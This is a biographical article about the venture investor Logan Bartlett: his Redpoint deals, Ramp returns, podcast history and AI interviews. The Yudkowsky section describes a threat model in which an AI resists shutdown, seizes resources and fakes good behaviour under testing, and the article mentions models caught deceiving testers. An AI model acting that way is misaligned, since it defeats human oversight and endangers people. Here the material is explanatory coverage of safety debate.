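# Logan Bartlett: venture investor and host of The Logan Bartlett Show

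## His career and investments at Battery Ventures and Redpoint

Logan Bartlett is a venture capital investor in New York and hosts a technology podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show. He is a managing director (a senior investor) at Redpoint Ventures, where he invests in software companies that already have customers and want to grow faster. His best-known investment is Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Investors valued Ramp at about $60 billion in October 2026.

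A venture capital firm pools money from outside investors, called limited partners, and uses it to buy stakes in young private companies. The limited partners are mostly pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds. They pay the firm an annual fee, usually about 2 percent of the fund, and let it keep a share of the profit, usually about 20 percent. Most companies in a fund return little, so the fund's result depends heavily on whether it holds one of the few that return many times their cost and make up for the rest.

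Companies sell shares in successive rounds (Series A, B, C), usually at a higher price each time. A growth investor like Bartlett typically buys at Series B or C, when both the risk of losing everything and the potential return multiple are lower than in earlier rounds.

Partners from two older firms, IVP and Brentwood, started Redpoint in 1999. Bartlett recounted that history in a November 2023 interview with the podcaster Erik Torenberg, which Pai (2023) transcribed in *Logan Bartlett, Redpoint Ventures, on Turpentine VC w Erik Torenburg*. He also explained that the growth partners raise their own fund and make their own decisions, separately from the early-stage partners. They want the growth fund to find its own companies rather than put more money into those the early fund already owns. A May 2025 TechCrunch article, *Redpoint raises $650M 3 years after its last big early-stage fund*,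 named Bartlett as one of four partners leading the growth side. Their latest fund, from 2024, was $740 million. At the customary 2 percent, annual fees would be nearly $15 million.

### From banking to Redpoint

Bartlett graduated from Washington and Lee University in Virginia in 2010, according to *Logan Bartlett* on the financial data site Zonebourse. He then spent four years in investment banking, as an analyst at Deutsche Bank and an associate at Spurrier Capital Partners. In 2013 he applied to Redpoint, which turned him down. He stayed in touch with Elliot Geidt, the investor who sent the rejection and is now one of his partners.

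Bartlett joined the venture firm Battery Ventures in 2014. He worked from its New York office on growth-stage business software, and Forbes put him on its "30 Under 30" list in 2017. FinSMEs reported on 15 January 2019 that Battery had promoted him to principal, a rank below partner. The report linked him to nine companies, including Amplitude and Pendo (which track how people use software), Braze (customer messaging), Dataiku (data analysis) and Workato (connecting business applications).

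It is hard to say how much of the credit for those deals belongs to Bartlett. A speaker biography from the investment firm StepStone Group describes him only as "helping lead" them. When Bartlett praised his Battery mentor, Neeraj Agrawal, to Torenberg, he listed Braze, Workato and Dataiku among Agrawal's successes. A junior investor often finds a company and does the analysis while a partner takes the board seat, and both can fairly claim the deal.

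By late 2019 he was thinking of raising his own fund. Redpoint's partners talked him out of it in two and a half weeks by arguing that he could inherit a brand instead of building one. They also wore Wu-Tang Clan Christmas sweaters to a dinner because he is a hip-hop fan. He says he was hired in December 2019, and Redpoint's *Logan Bartlett* profile gives 2020 as the year he joined. He is still at Redpoint, which lists him as managing director. The *Logan Bartlett* entry in Draftboard, a contacts directory, gave the same title in September 2026.

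### Deals led, deals supported and seats on boards

The investor who leads a round negotiates the price and terms with the company, usually writes the largest cheque and often joins the board. A board observer attends meetings but, unlike a board member, can't vote on the company's decisions. These distinctions matter for Bartlett because nearly all the public detail about his deals comes from short biographies that he or his employers probably supplied, and they contradict one another.

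StepStone Group credited him with leading seven investments at Redpoint and supporting two. The Twenty Minute VC's introduction to him in *Is Now Really the Best Time to Be Investing?* (2022) added AcuityMD to the deals he had led and also listed Cribl among them. Web Summit Qatar's *Logan Bartlett* speaker page lists some of his board roles, and Draftboard has a longer and probably newer list. The table uses StepStone Group's credit for each deal unless it names another source.

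| Company | Business | Bartlett's part in the deal | Board role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Corporate cards, expense software | Led | None listed |
| Monte Carlo | Catching errors in company data | Led | None listed |
| Crossbeam | Comparing customer lists with partner firms | Led | Member (Web Summit Qatar, Zonebourse) |
| Materialize | Databases for live data | Led | Member (Draftboard) or observer (Web Summit Qatar) |
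| FloQast | Accounting software | Led | Observer |
| Cyera | Data security | Led | Observer (Draftboard) |
| Scribe | Turning work steps into written guides | Led | Observer (Draftboard) |
| AcuityMD | Sales software for medical device makers | Led (20VC) | Member (Draftboard, Zonebourse) |
| Cribl | Routing data from computer systems | Supported, or led (20VC) | None listed |
| Workato | Connecting business applications | Supported | None listed |

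He therefore has a vote at two or three of these companies. Crossbeam is uncertain because Draftboard doesn't list it. The sums are modest by 2026 standards. NFX's *Logan Bartlett* investor profile lists a $31 million Series A for AcuityMD in May 2022 and a $45 million Series B in June 2024, as well as a $25 million Series B for Scribe in February 2024. These are round totals from all investors.

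### Ramp from $1.1 billion to $60 billion

Redpoint did not lead Ramp's April 2021 funding round. Ramp (2021) named D1 Capital Partners and Stripe as the sources of the $115 million in new money and listed Redpoint among eight supporting investors. Bartlett may well have led the deal within Redpoint, meaning he brought it in and argued for it.

Ramp raised the money in two parts. Jin and Clark reported in *Stripe Invests in Brex Rival Ramp at $1.6 Billion Valuation* that D1 led the first, $65 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion including the new money. According to TBPN Digest's *Logan Bartlett* (2025), a summary of his March 2025 interview on the technology talk show TBPN, Bartlett said he had invested in Ramp at valuations of $1 billion, $3.5 billion and roughly $8 billion. The first of these is consistent with the part D1 led. He agreed to the last investment in December 2021, just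 before interest rates rose and technology prices fell.

For some time that third purchase looked poor. Ramp was valued at $7.65 billion in 2024, according to The Next Web, slightly below the valuation at which he had bought. Its valuation reached $13 billion in March 2025, $32 billion that November and $44 billion in June 2026. In October 2026, Dragoneer and Thrive Capital led a round of about $1.85 billion at a valuation of roughly $60 billion before the new money, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the research firm Sacra.

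If Redpoint had invested $10 million at each of Bartlett's three prices, and Ramp had issued no new shares since, then at a $60 billion valuation the first investment would be worth about $545 million, the second $171 million and the third $75 million. Together, that is 26 times the $30 million invested. But venture firms often put in more money as a company grows. If Redpoint had instead invested $10 million, $20 million and $70 million, the overall multiple would be 14. New shares lower all of these figures. If later rounds shrank the early investors' stake by a fifth, the multiple on the first investment would fall from 55 to 44.

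None of the funding announcements gives the size of Redpoint's stake, so the real figure could be well outside that range. Redpoint may also have sold some shares. The $13 billion valuation came from a sale in which investors bought $150 million of stock from employees and early backers (GIC, 2025). Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *Ramp Raises Series F at $44 Billion Valuation* (2026) doesn't name Redpoint among the returning investors, but that proves little, because early investors commonly stop buying once a company gets this expensive. Most of the gain will remain unrealized until Ramp lists its shares or someone buys the company.

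Even a small stake in Ramp would matter a great deal to Redpoint. At a $60 billion valuation, 1.2 percent of Ramp is worth $720 million, about as much as Redpoint's entire $725 million growth fund from 2021. A 1.2 percent stake cost about $13 million in the round that valued Ramp at $1.1 billion.

Ramp is some evidence of Bartlett's good judgment, since he invested three times and told colleagues through three flat years that he could see no ceiling on the business. It is weaker evidence that he sees what others miss, because Founders Fund, Thrive, Coatue and Stripe had all invested by April 2021. His own description of the job is more accurate. He told Torenberg that Redpoint's name gets its investors into the room with the important companies, but that the individual partner then has to win the deal and should expect to win half at best. Everyone also picks Ramp as the example because it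 worked. Judging him properly would take the returns on all his deals, which Redpoint does not publish.

### Whether he is an AI investor

Redpoint's profile says Bartlett invests in enterprise software, mostly at Series B and C. Samir Kaji added AI when introducing him in the interview *Navigating growth stage investing in today's AI driven market with Logan Bartlett*, but Bartlett's deals fit Redpoint's description better.

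The clearest candidate for an AI investment by Bartlett is n8n, a Berlin company whose software lets customers build automated workflows, increasingly with AI models in them. Draftboard lists n8n among his investments, but a directory entry is weak evidence that the deal was his. Redpoint's own page, *n8n*, dates the firm's first investment to the 2025 Series C and names no partner. Accel led that $180 million round at a $2.5 billion valuation, and Redpoint was one of several other investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia backs $180M round for workflow automation startup n8n* (2025). The software company SAP invested in May 2026 at a $5.2 billion valuation, according to Sacra.

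Others at Redpoint have a stronger claim to the label. *Announcing Patrick Chase's Promotion to Managing Director* (Dharmaraj, Bard and colleagues, 2025) credits Chase with a central part in several AI and software investments, including Modal, LiveKit and Ideogram. Bartlett was one of the seven partners who signed it.

AI has changed the prices of the companies he already held, and Ramp has benefited. The news site Zawya said Ramp's valuation jumped to $44 billion because investors hope AI will take over expense reports, invoices and bookkeeping. Sacra put Ramp's annualized revenue at $1.225 billion at the end of 2025, so the October 2026 price is about 49 times that figure. If revenue has doubled since then, the multiple is still above 24.

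Valuations of ordinary software companies, by contrast, have fallen. According to SaaStr's summary of Redpoint's 2026 market update, the median listed software company was valued at 4.1 times its expected revenue for the coming year, down from a peak of about 22 in 2021. Investors fear that AI will replace some of these products or let customers build their own. Bartlett helped write the update. In a post about it, *A look at why Dotcom Bubble comparisons to the AI boom are off* (2026), he noted that software for a single industry had gained 3 percent in twelve months, while software sold across all industries had lost 35 percent. Most of the companies he has backed sell across industries, with AcuityMD the clear exception. They are private, so they have no daily share price to show how much of the fall applies to them.

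### How he chooses companies and thinks about price

Bartlett has for years been less strict about price than his banking background might suggest. In a 2020 interview with the law firm Cooley, he said that the very best private companies, which he put at 0.01 percent, could largely set their own price. He also warned that companies that had sold shares at prices based on next year's growth would struggle to raise money again if that growth didn't come. During the pandemic, he scheduled calls with no agenda to get to know founders.

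He turned this into something like a rule on The Twenty Minute VC in August 2022. Bartlett said investors should look far enough ahead to ask whether something is bound to happen and, if it is, invest without getting "too hung up on the 10 million here 10 million there". Buteau later collected quotations from the episode's automatic captions. By 2025 Bartlett was arguing that an investor who worries about the entry price usually has doubts about the company.

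The arithmetic supports Bartlett when a company does as well as Ramp. Paying 10 percent more in the first round would have cut a 55-fold gain to 50, and haggling might have lost the deal. The argument fails when the difference in price is larger. Bartlett's first and third purchases of Ramp were about a year apart, and the first has earned roughly seven times as much per dollar as the third. He allows for this by limiting the rule to prices "within a reasonable range," in TBPN Digest's words. A harder problem is that investors can feel the same conviction when they are wrong, as many who overpaid in 2021 did.

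He has been more cautious about AI startups. He told Torenberg in 2023 that investors had learned nothing from 2021, and that he doubted AI could justify valuations of $500 million or $1 billion for companies with no revenue. He said it had been easier to predict the losers than the winners in railroads, telephones and personal computers. He added that the internet boom had produced perhaps only seven very valuable companies, and that Apple and Google had taken most of the gains in mobile phones. He thought venture capital as a whole held three to five times too much money.

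In March 2025 Bartlett still expected most of the value from AI to go to Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but he expected hundreds of billions of dollars to be left for new companies, much as mobile phones had made Uber possible. He balked at the robot maker Figure AI, which was then raising money at a valuation of about $40 billion, because he could not see how its investors or employees would ever cash out at a profit. He could have defended a valuation nearer $10 billion.

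The 2026 update is more optimistic, at least about the boom as a whole. Redpoint argues that demand already exists, according to City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble*. Telecom companies in the 1990s laid fibre largely with borrowed money and used less than 3 percent of it, whereas customers have now committed to more than 90 percent of new data centre capacity before construction starts. Kellogg and Rike add in *Redpoint - 2026 State of the Market Report* that the biggest builders are paying mainly from their own cash flow.

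That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody wants the computing power. It is less reassuring as evidence of future revenue, because each commitment depends on the company that made it being able to honor it, and a handful of AI companies and cloud providers account for much of the demand. Bartlett and two colleagues also wrote the update for Redpoint's limited partners, whose money the firm manages and from whom it will want to raise more.

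Strong demand also doesn't make a startup cheap, and price was Bartlett's worry in 2023. He invests between Series A and Series E. In 2025 the median AI startup was valued 38 percent above its non-AI peers at Series A and 193 percent above them at Series E and later, according to Walker (2026) in *State of Private Markets*.

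## How a Twitter account became The Logan Bartlett Show

Before he had a podcast, Bartlett was known for making fun of venture capital on Twitter. He posted as an exaggerated venture capitalist, a character he compared to the pundit that Stephen Colbert used to play on television. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded the publishing software WordPress, called him "one of the most hilarious people on Twitter" after appearing on the podcast in February 2025. By then the show was on its third name. It had started in 2022 with three hosts joking about tech news and become a series of long interviews with company founders.

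### Why an investor wanted an audience

The technology journalist Eric Newcomer came across Bartlett through his tweets and wrote about him in November 2021 in *A Twitter Troll's Take on the Future of Investing*. Many of the tweets seemed to belittle investors. Newcomer presented this as deliberate, since founders were already rolling their eyes at venture capitalists and an investor did better to be in on the joke.

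Bartlett let Newcomer publish a slide deck he had shown to some of Redpoint's limited partners. Investors used to build a reputation by picking winners, and that reputation helped them win the next good deal. Bartlett thought this cycle was breaking down because publishing and star power now also influenced which investor a founder chose.

He explained the change in October 2022 on Dead Cat, a podcast Newcomer hosted with Tom Dotan, in an episode called *VC Twitter Ghostwriters (w/Logan Bartlett)* (2022). Bartlett compared venture capital in the early 2000s to broadcast television, because a handful of firms controlled the money and founders came to them. Investors passed deals to one another, so an investor mostly needed other investors to like him. After 2008, firms began to specialize and show some personality, like cable channels, led by Andreessen Horowitz. By 2020 money was so plentiful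 that a founder could choose an investor the way a viewer chooses something to stream. Bartlett said it was better in venture capital to be Donald Trump than Jeb Bush, since coming second in a deal earns an investor nothing and he was therefore better off being loved by a few founders than being found pleasant by many.

One of Bartlett's claims from 2021 has aged badly. He told Newcomer that many older firms with superb past returns were "dead looking forward", in part because Tiger Global and other big funds were buying stakes so fast and at such high prices. Two years later, in the Torenberg interview that Pai transcribed, he said people had greatly exaggerated the death of mid-sized firms, and that the "best" funds of 2021 had been the worst investors.

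Bartlett was modest about what an audience had done for him. On Dead Cat, he asked why a founder would pick him, a 34-year-old from finance who had never run a company, over someone with far more success. He had seen an audience help when founders felt they already knew him, but he couldn't put a number on it. In *Is Personal Brand the Next Wave of VC Strategy?*, Finkelstein (2022), whose firm invests in Redpoint's funds, asked him whether publishing was a critical tool for finding deals.

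The harm from jokes is harder to see, because a founder who dislikes one usually just doesn't call. Bartlett told Newcomer about one exception. Rashad Assir, a comedian on Redpoint's staff, made a video contrasting the advice investors gave six months earlier (hire everyone, pour money into marketing) with their advice now (do you really need a marketing department?). The video mocked fickle investors, but one chief executive thought it made light of layoffs and vowed never to work with such a firm. The joke got about 2,000 likes, while the complaint got about 60. Redpoint still discussed internally whether jokes were worth the dislike.

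Bartlett doesn't follow his own Trump rule very far. He told Newcomer that extreme polarization wasn't in his personality, and he told Torenberg that strangers yelling at him online messed up his day.

He also insisted he wrote his own tweets. The news site Insider had just run an anonymous account by someone who claimed to earn $200,000 a year ghostwriting for venture capitalists. Bartlett said a few friends sent him ideas for free, and he doubted that such a busy paid market could exist without him hearing about it. By then he was putting more effort into the podcast than into Twitter. His followers wanted jokes and lost interest when he tried anything else, and some people who met him expected him to be in character.

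### Three Cartoon Avatars

Bartlett started the podcast in early February 2022, after seeing the success of All-In, a show hosted by four wealthy technology investors. He wanted to copy parts of it, but from the viewpoint of an investor still building his career, as a contrast to what he called "self-proclaimed billionaires".

He had two co-hosts. One was Nikita Bier, an app developer whose next product, Gas, reached number one in the app store that autumn. The show's notes identify the other only as Zak, with the Twitter handle @zck. Their sixth episode, *Super Pumped, BitConnect's Possible Ponzi Scheme*, is a fair example of the early format. They spent 15 minutes on a television drama about Uber, seven on a music video by Randi Zuckerberg (the sister of Facebook's founder), and less than four on an alleged crypto Ponzi scheme.

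The name probably refers to the cartoon profile pictures that were common on tech Twitter, one for each host. Bartlett explained it in episode 20, but the published notes list only the segment's heading. The show dropped "Three" from its name when the co-hosts left. Episode 14, *Lux Capital's Josh Wolfe talks Musk*, still used the full name, but by 2 June 2022 a listener's review on Apple Podcasts called the show Cartoon Avatars.

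Bier left to start a company. Bartlett told Newcomer that the show was then "just me" until about April, when Zach Weinberg joined him. Weinberg, an entrepreneur who later ran the biotech company Curie.Bio, is not the Zak mentioned earlier. An August 2022 listener review called Weinberg "the man" and described the old hosts as timid gigglers, too unfunny for comedy and too dull for a tech show.

### The cryptocurrency debates

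Weinberg thought most of crypto was useless, and Bartlett brought on people who disagreed. The June 2022 episode *Interview with Ramp's Eric Glyman* opened with a 68-minute debate between Weinberg and Mike Dudas, a crypto investor.

Dudas spent 13 minutes on his background and five on what excited him about crypto. Weinberg then spent eight on his objections. They went through crypto's supposed uses one at a time, starting with protection against inflation, where Weinberg had to say whether he owned any crypto. The longest part, 13 minutes, was about banking in foreign countries. They then compared a wire transfer with a payment in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. They finished with banks' identity checks on customers, and with insurance.

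This is a good way to test a payments product, because crypto has to beat something people can already use. But it suits the skeptic, because comparing crypto with a wire transfer does little to test whether crypto will make possible things that nobody has built yet.

Other debates followed. In July, Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, announced a Web3 company in *Chaos Monkey's author Antonio García Martínez talks book, Facebook conspiracy theories* (2022), and then had to defend it against Weinberg. Web3 is a loose name for internet services that run on blockchains and are partly owned by their users. In September the show went on stage for the first time, at a New York conference run by the venture firm Primary, where Weinberg debated David Hoffman, co-founder of the crypto media company Bankless. This time an outsider, Sahil Bloom, moderated, and each side had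 only about two minutes to open. The half-hour debate, in *NYT CEO Meredith Kopit Levien, Bankless' David Hoffman and Zach Weinberg* (2022), also covered why venture firms were backing crypto at all.

The entrepreneur Liron Shapira called the show the debate forum the tech industry had lacked. The debates were slightly lopsided, though. Weinberg faced different defenders of crypto each time, so he had more practice than any of them, and some listeners came to hear him win. One reviewer said they could listen to him "dismantle" crypto promoters all day.

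In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt after customers tried to withdraw money that it no longer had. Weinberg returned to the show about a week later for *Zach Weinberg Returns, His Take on FTX, Venture's Culpability* (2022). According to the episode's description, everything he had said about crypto was "suddenly proven right".

That is too generous. FTX failed because the people running it misused customers' deposits, which can also happen at a company holding ordinary dollars. The collapse was a good reason to distrust crypto companies and the investors who had vouched for them. It didn't show whether a stablecoin is cheaper than a wire transfer, which was the kind of question Weinberg and Dudas had argued about. Crypto's defenders also argued that in decentralized finance, software holds the money instead of a company, so no manager can quietly spend it. Bartlett and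 Weinberg discussed that idea for six and a half minutes, but the notes list no defender of crypto among the guests. They spent about as long on how far venture firms were to blame, which was an awkward subject for Bartlett because he works at one.

### The new name and the people behind it

On 21 January 2023, the first six and a half minutes of episode 48, *Peter Reinhardt (Founder/CEO, Segment/Charm Industrial)* (2023), introduced the podcast under its new name, The Logan Bartlett Show. That month also saw the publication of *Logan Bartlett's reluctant journey to tech podcast stardom* (Lidsky, 2023), a profile by the journalist David Lidsky, who had met Bartlett for lunch in New York the previous November. The profile's opening, which Trusted Insight republished, describes Bartlett as ready to become a podcast celebrity "at least for one more year". He continued podcasting for more than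 two and a half years.

The old notes had described a Saturday morning podcast about tech news with Bartlett's friends. By February 2025, the description on Apple Podcasts was aimed at chief executives, investors and board members, and advertised lessons from people who had built important startups. Most episodes were now a single long interview, though the show still covered news occasionally. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Bartlett recorded a bonus episode with two journalists, Dan Primack of Axios and Newcomer, according to Metacast's *The Logan Bartlett Show* (2022).

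Redpoint published the show under each of its names and supplied much of the staff. The 2022 credits list Josh Machiz, the partner who ran Redpoint's marketing, as executive producer and Assir as one of two producers. Assir made comedy for friends on Snapchat before finding a large audience on TikTok with impressions of office workers, according to The Information's *The TikTok Creator Bringing Comedy to Venture Capital*. Redpoint hired him to do similar impressions of investors. By 2025 he was the podcast's executive producer.

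Bartlett told Newcomer that Redpoint made the hire because it needed someone focused on publishing. The firm's investors would agree at a strategy meeting that publishing was a priority, but only one or two would then do anything about it. The others never got to it because a call with the next founder always came first.

Redpoint had raised huge, much-publicized funds just before the internet bubble burst, and Bartlett told Torenberg that the partners then avoided the press for about 15 years. He found it ironic that he now had a podcast. He did the show partly because investors only give advice and someone else decides, whereas he controlled the show and could keep improving it with, as he put it, 10 percent of his brain.

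It is unclear how many people listened to the podcast. Redpoint had roughly 70,000 followers on Instagram and more than 40,000 on TikTok in September 2025, according to Axios' *Josh Machiz joins Lightspeed Venture Partners as CMO*. But those are the firm's accounts, and people may have followed them for Assir's sketches, so the counts are a poor guide to the podcast's audience.

### Interviewing the companies he had backed

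Some of Bartlett's guests ran companies he had invested in. After the Dudas debate, the rest of episode 20 was an 80-minute interview with Eric Glyman, Ramp's chief executive. They discussed what Ramp does, how Glyman chose his investors and how he arrived at a valuation. Redpoint stood to gain if that valuation rose, and the startup founders Bartlett wanted as listeners were also potential Ramp customers.

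A month later he interviewed Bill Magnuson of Braze, a company he had worked on at Battery. The notes to *Braze's Bill Magnuson talks the "aha moment" and advice for entrepreneurs* (2022) introduce Magnuson as a friend. Spenser Skates of Amplitude, another Battery company, appeared in March 2023, and Yotam Segev of Cyera appeared in May 2025.

The notes for the Ramp and Cyera episodes don't mention Redpoint's stakes in the companies, though one added sentence would have been enough to disclose them. The Cyera notes describe the company as one of the fastest-growing security startups in the world, and the standard paragraph about Redpoint underneath names four other investments. Bartlett may well have told listeners about the stakes during the recordings, since it would have been odd to discuss Ramp's investors with Glyman and leave himself out. The Ramp investment also wasn't a secret. Ramp's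 author page for Bartlett mentions both it and the podcast.

He was more open about his own firm. In *Scott Raney and Satish Dharmaraj (Investors, Redpoint) Breakdown Venture Capital* (2023), he interviewed two of his partners, described in the notes as Redpoint's most senior investors.

An Apple reviewer complained on 21 June 2022, ten days after the Glyman interview, that the show was a poor imitation of All-In made "to mostly promote their own investments". Another praised Bartlett in October 2023 for asking follow-up questions and pushing back on guests. The guest list is better evidence than two anonymous reviews. Podfriend, a podcast site, lists 11 numbered episodes of *The Logan Bartlett Show* from 25 April to 12 September 2025. Two featured companies that Redpoint had backed, Cyera and Snowflake, though the Snowflake guest was its former head of sales. The others included the heads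 of Salesforce, the aircraft maker Boom and the Taser maker Axon, none of them known Redpoint investments. Bartlett and Axon's Rick Smith spent about six minutes on deaths linked to Tasers and how the media saw them, which a promotional interview would be unlikely to cover.

So the charge of mostly promoting his own investments doesn't fit the later show. A less obvious problem remains with guests he hadn't backed. During the Dead Cat conversation, one of the hosts pointed out that venture investors have a strong incentive to be nice to everyone, because there is usually room for one more investor in a round. A founder Bartlett interviewed might be raising money next year, which gives Bartlett a reason to go easy on almost any startup guest that disclosure wouldn't remove.

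### Whether the show still runs

The show has probably ended. In June 2026, the newest episode on Podfriend was Bartlett's interview with Bret Taylor, chief executive of the AI company Sierra and chairman of OpenAI, from 12 September 2025. It is numbered 150, but Podfriend lists 163 episodes, presumably because some were unnumbered extras.

The pace had already dropped. Bartlett released nine episodes in the eight weeks to 20 June 2025, then none until his interviews with Marc Benioff of Salesforce on 29 August and Taylor two weeks later. Axios reported in September that Machiz was leaving Redpoint to become chief marketing officer at the venture firm Lightspeed. The departure and the slowdown may not be connected, since the Axios report doesn't mention the podcast and Assir had already replaced Machiz in its credits. Neither Bartlett nor Redpoint appears to have announced an end to the show,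 but it has gone nine months without a new episode, and its notes had listed one for every Friday.

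## His interviews about AI and its risks

By January 2023 Bartlett had interviewed Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Over the next 16 months he spoke to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and to the heads of two companies building it, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. After that, he treated AI mostly as a business subject.

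The notes for these episodes list each topic and the minute it started. They show what Bartlett asked about and how long he spent on it, but the guests' replies have to come from other sources.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky, May 2023

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. By 2023 he had decided that this work was failing, and he was saying so on one podcast after another. A forum post, *eliezer on the lunar society podcast*, welcomed his "real media blitz tour". Dwarkesh Patel, the host of that podcast, had spent four hours offering reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky had argued against them.

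Bartlett released his own interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on 6 May 2023, less than two months after OpenAI launched GPT-4. *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2023) runs for 3 hours and 18 minutes. Its web address still contains an earlier, starker title, *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity from AI*.

In the notes, Bartlett called Yudkowsky a brilliant mind who "genuinely believes all of the stuff he says". He wanted to understand AI better and to hear how Yudkowsky had reached his conclusion. He also hoped to "bridge the divide" between people who think humanity is heading for disaster and people who think AI is no big deal.

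Bartlett first asked Yudkowsky how he would define AI, then asked about fire alarms. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky had argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave a building without looking foolish, and that nothing would do the same for AI. They then discussed Yudkowsky's past. In 2000 he had set up the Singularity Institute, the forerunner of his present organization, to build superhuman AI quickly, because he assumed that a smarter mind would also be more moral. Bartlett spent 12 minutes on how Yudkowsky came to doubt that assumption.

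The second hour was more technical. They discussed whether AI might improve suddenly (a "fast takeoff"), how developers train it, and protein folding. Bartlett then spent 22 minutes on a topic listed in the notes as "the deadly stuff".

These topics follow an argument Yudkowsky had made many times in talks and essays. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on a measure called a loss function. He argues that this produces good scores but doesn't let anyone choose what goals the system will have once it is smarter than its makers. He compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

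Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. A very capable system whose goals differed from ours would therefore have a reason to get rid of us, even if it had no ill will toward us. It could do so without an army of robots. In Yudkowsky's usual example, a system that understood proteins well enough could design new ones, email the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and use the resulting proteins to build whatever it needed.

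Bartlett then objected twice, asking why this outcome was inevitable and, eight minutes later, whether the industry could develop AI first and fix the problems afterwards. The second is a natural question for a software investor, because software companies routinely release products with faults and repair them later.

Yudkowsky usually replies that people can only learn from mistakes they survive. Engineers blew up a lot of rockets before they built reliable ones, but nobody gets a second try with a system that can kill everyone. Testing weaker systems may not help, because a system clever enough to recognize a test can behave well until it no longer has to. He thinks disaster is the default outcome because nobody has a method that would work the first time, and companies racing each other won't stop to find one.

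Much of this depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If its abilities grow gradually, and weak systems show the same faults as strong ones, developers will have many chances to learn before a mistake is fatal. Researchers have since caught AI models deceiving their testers. This is evidence for the fault Yudkowsky described, but it also supports his critics, because the researchers found it while the models could still do little harm.

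"Inevitable" was also too strong a word for what Yudkowsky believed. He wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, which would make no sense if he thought nothing could help. Bartlett got him to explain this late in the interview by asking for the most optimistic path to survival, which they discussed for 14 minutes.

He was slower to ask why anything superintelligent would pursue ending humanity, another basic question and the one most newcomers want answered first. He raised it only after three hours. A listener who assumed that the machine must hate people would have struggled with much of the earlier discussion.

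Bartlett's last question, about the role of venture capitalists, took up about four minutes. It was a good question for him to ask, since it concerned his own trade, but it deserved more time. Venture firms fund some of the companies that train advanced models and many more that pay to use them. If competition between AI labs makes a disaster likely, investors are helping to finance that competition.

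Yudkowsky has not softened his views since. In Sam Harris's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), he and Nate Soares discussed their new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and why they believe superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity.

### Dario Amodei, October 2023

Bartlett's interview with Amodei came out on 6 October 2023 as *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Amazon had agreed to invest in Anthropic less than two weeks before the interview came out. Much of the 109-minute interview was about business, including Anthropic's customers, FTX's earlier investment in it and Amodei's advice for people building products with AI.

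After about 15 minutes, though, Bartlett asked whether AI safety and scaling (making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data) were intertwined. This is the central dispute about Anthropic. The company argues that researchers must study the most capable models to make them safe. Yudkowsky and others reply that every new lab speeds up the race.

Bartlett spent two minutes on whether AI companies should pause. He later spent seven on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was then less than three weeks old. In the policy, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous and said it would pause training if the safeguards fell behind. The second discussion was probably the more useful one about a pause, because it concerned a specific promise that outsiders could later check.

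At 59 minutes, Bartlett asked whether AI would destroy humanity. According to the notes, the conversation moved 35 seconds later to the differences between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He returned to the question 38 minutes after that and asked for a probability.

Amodei put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate combined the risks of a model going wrong by itself, people or governments misusing one, AI provoking conflict between them, and society failing to cope.

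People often quote this as Amodei's "p(doom)", or probability of doom, which many readers take to mean human extinction. His wording was broader and could include a terrible war that AI helped to start, even if most people survived it. The range was also a personal judgment rather than a calculation, as its width suggests.

The obvious follow-up was why anyone would build a technology with those odds, which Bartlett had partly covered more than an hour earlier when he asked about scaling and safety. After the estimate, he spent about four minutes on misuse and then let Amodei finish with his hopes for AI.

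In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That is the top of his earlier range, but his wording was vaguer, so it doesn't prove that he had become more worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly and sensibly.

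His numbers are still part of the public debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the 25 percent next to an estimate of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. But Hinton was estimating the chance of human extinction, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Sam Altman, May 2024

Altman spoke to Bartlett on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech, images and text together. The interview appeared on 14 May 2024 as *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI*. It ran for 47 minutes, less than half as long as Amodei's.

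They talked first about the new model. Altman described using it as an assistant on a phone beside him while he concentrated on other work, according to *I watched Sam Altman's first interview post GPT4o launch*, from the AI newsletter RoboNuggets. They then discussed how OpenAI makes money and how AI would affect jobs.

Altman treated artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a point on a continuous path of progress. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His view matters for safety because a rule that takes effect when a company "reaches AGI" is of little use if nobody can say when that happens. A rule about specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, is easier to apply.

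Bartlett then spent about six and a half minutes on the main safety topics, compared with more than nine on Altman's personal and professional challenges. He spent less than a minute on interpretability (research into what happens inside a model), a little over two minutes on ethics and regulation, a minute and a half on safety in general, and just under two minutes on fast takeoff. A year earlier, Bartlett and Yudkowsky had spent 13 minutes discussing an interview with Altman.

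This is partly because Altman had a product to promote and Bartlett had much less time than with Yudkowsky or Amodei. Still, six and a half minutes is too little for four hard subjects, and any one of them could have filled that time.

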